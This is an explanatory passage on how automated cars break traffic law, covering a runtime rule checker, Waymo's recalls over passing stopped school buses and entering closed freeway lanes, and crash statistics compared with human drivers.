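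In the main example, a car travelling at 5 m/s is about to reach a point where its lane divides. A vehicle in the left branch is also travelling at 5 m/s, and one in the right branch is travelling at 2 m/s. The rule is that a collision must be more than two seconds away. Going right violates the rule, because the car closes the 5.5-metre gap at 3 m/s and would collide in about 1.8 seconds. Going left is safe because the gap stays the same. If the car first slows to 2 m/s, it doesn't reach the division within two seconds, and MakSafe reports no violation.

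A check took 23 to 61 microseconds with 10 to 50 other vehicles, which allows more than 16,000 checks a second. The checks are this fast partly because they assume that other vehicles keep their current acceleration. If the vehicle on the left braked, the result for that branch could be wrong.

The example rule also isn't a traffic law. Two cars travelling five metres apart at 70 mph satisfy the rule because they will never collide while their speeds stay equal. But they are much closer together than the two-second gap in rule 126 allows, and the collision proof would require the car behind to brake.

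### School buses

Deployed robotaxis provide the largest record of automated cars breaking traffic law. Most of the official findings concern Waymo, the American company owned by Alphabet. Jian and colleagues cite reports that Tesla's driving software committed lane and traffic-signal violations during a trial in China, and that a Baidu robotaxi stopped inside a junction and caused long queues.

Texas, like other American states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. The company explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

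Waymo's software already had features that stop the car from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as being in the bus's way. The car then drove on to clear the path, so the features in effect overrode its legal duty to stay stopped. They had not caused this problem before the change.

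Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, so that avoiding obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it said the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, so police issued roughly one such citation per 1.2 million miles over those seven weeks.

Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 illegal passes in the school year by January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Coglianese's *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) gives the number of vehicles covered by the inquiry as 2,895.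 The repair didn't stop the violations, but the count alone doesn't prove that it failed, since the period after the repair was much longer than the period before.

A later incident had a different cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Its decision would have been correct if the answer had been true.

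### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo's cars also drove into closed freeway construction areas 13 times in April and May 2026, six in the Phoenix area and seven near San Francisco (The Washington Times, 2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The fault could therefore lie in the ranking of rules, the car's perception, or both.

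The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, according to a copy of the recall notice, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reported that 11 more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. In another case, a car briefly drove onto the hard shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing the traffic.

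California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, with the remedy for now being to keep them off freeways. A second recall on the same day concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

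### The collision record

Over the same period, the cars had far fewer crashes than human drivers. In September 2026, Waymo published an analysis of 270 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June, in five metropolitan areas:

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% |
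| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% |

Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes for the first row, which implies about 185 actual crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. An earlier Waymo paper on 56.7 million miles, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, found similar reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

Waymo uses human crash rates on surface streets as its benchmark, so the comparison is of little use for judging freeway driving, where the construction-zone incidents happened. The crash and violation records overlap for school buses, but they measure different things. Waymo reported no collisions from the early school-bus violations or the closed-lane incidents in the autumn, so none of them made the crash figures worse.

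Illegal passes of a school bus could be dangerous even if none has caused a collision. Suppose, for illustration, that each pass had a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a child. After 50 passes, the chance of no collision would still be about 95%. Crash statistics would reveal the danger only after many more passes, while a count of violations reveals it straight away.

A car can also obey every traffic rule and still hit someone who appears too late for it to stop. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, after the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car. The child had minor injuries, and the regulator opened an investigation.

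Nobody has published a comparison for violations as thorough as the one for crashes. A fair one would need to count how often autonomous cars and human drivers each met a stopped school bus and how often they passed it illegally. Human drivers may not do well, since the NTSB reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus at the Austin stop on 12 January, four of them before the Waymo car did.
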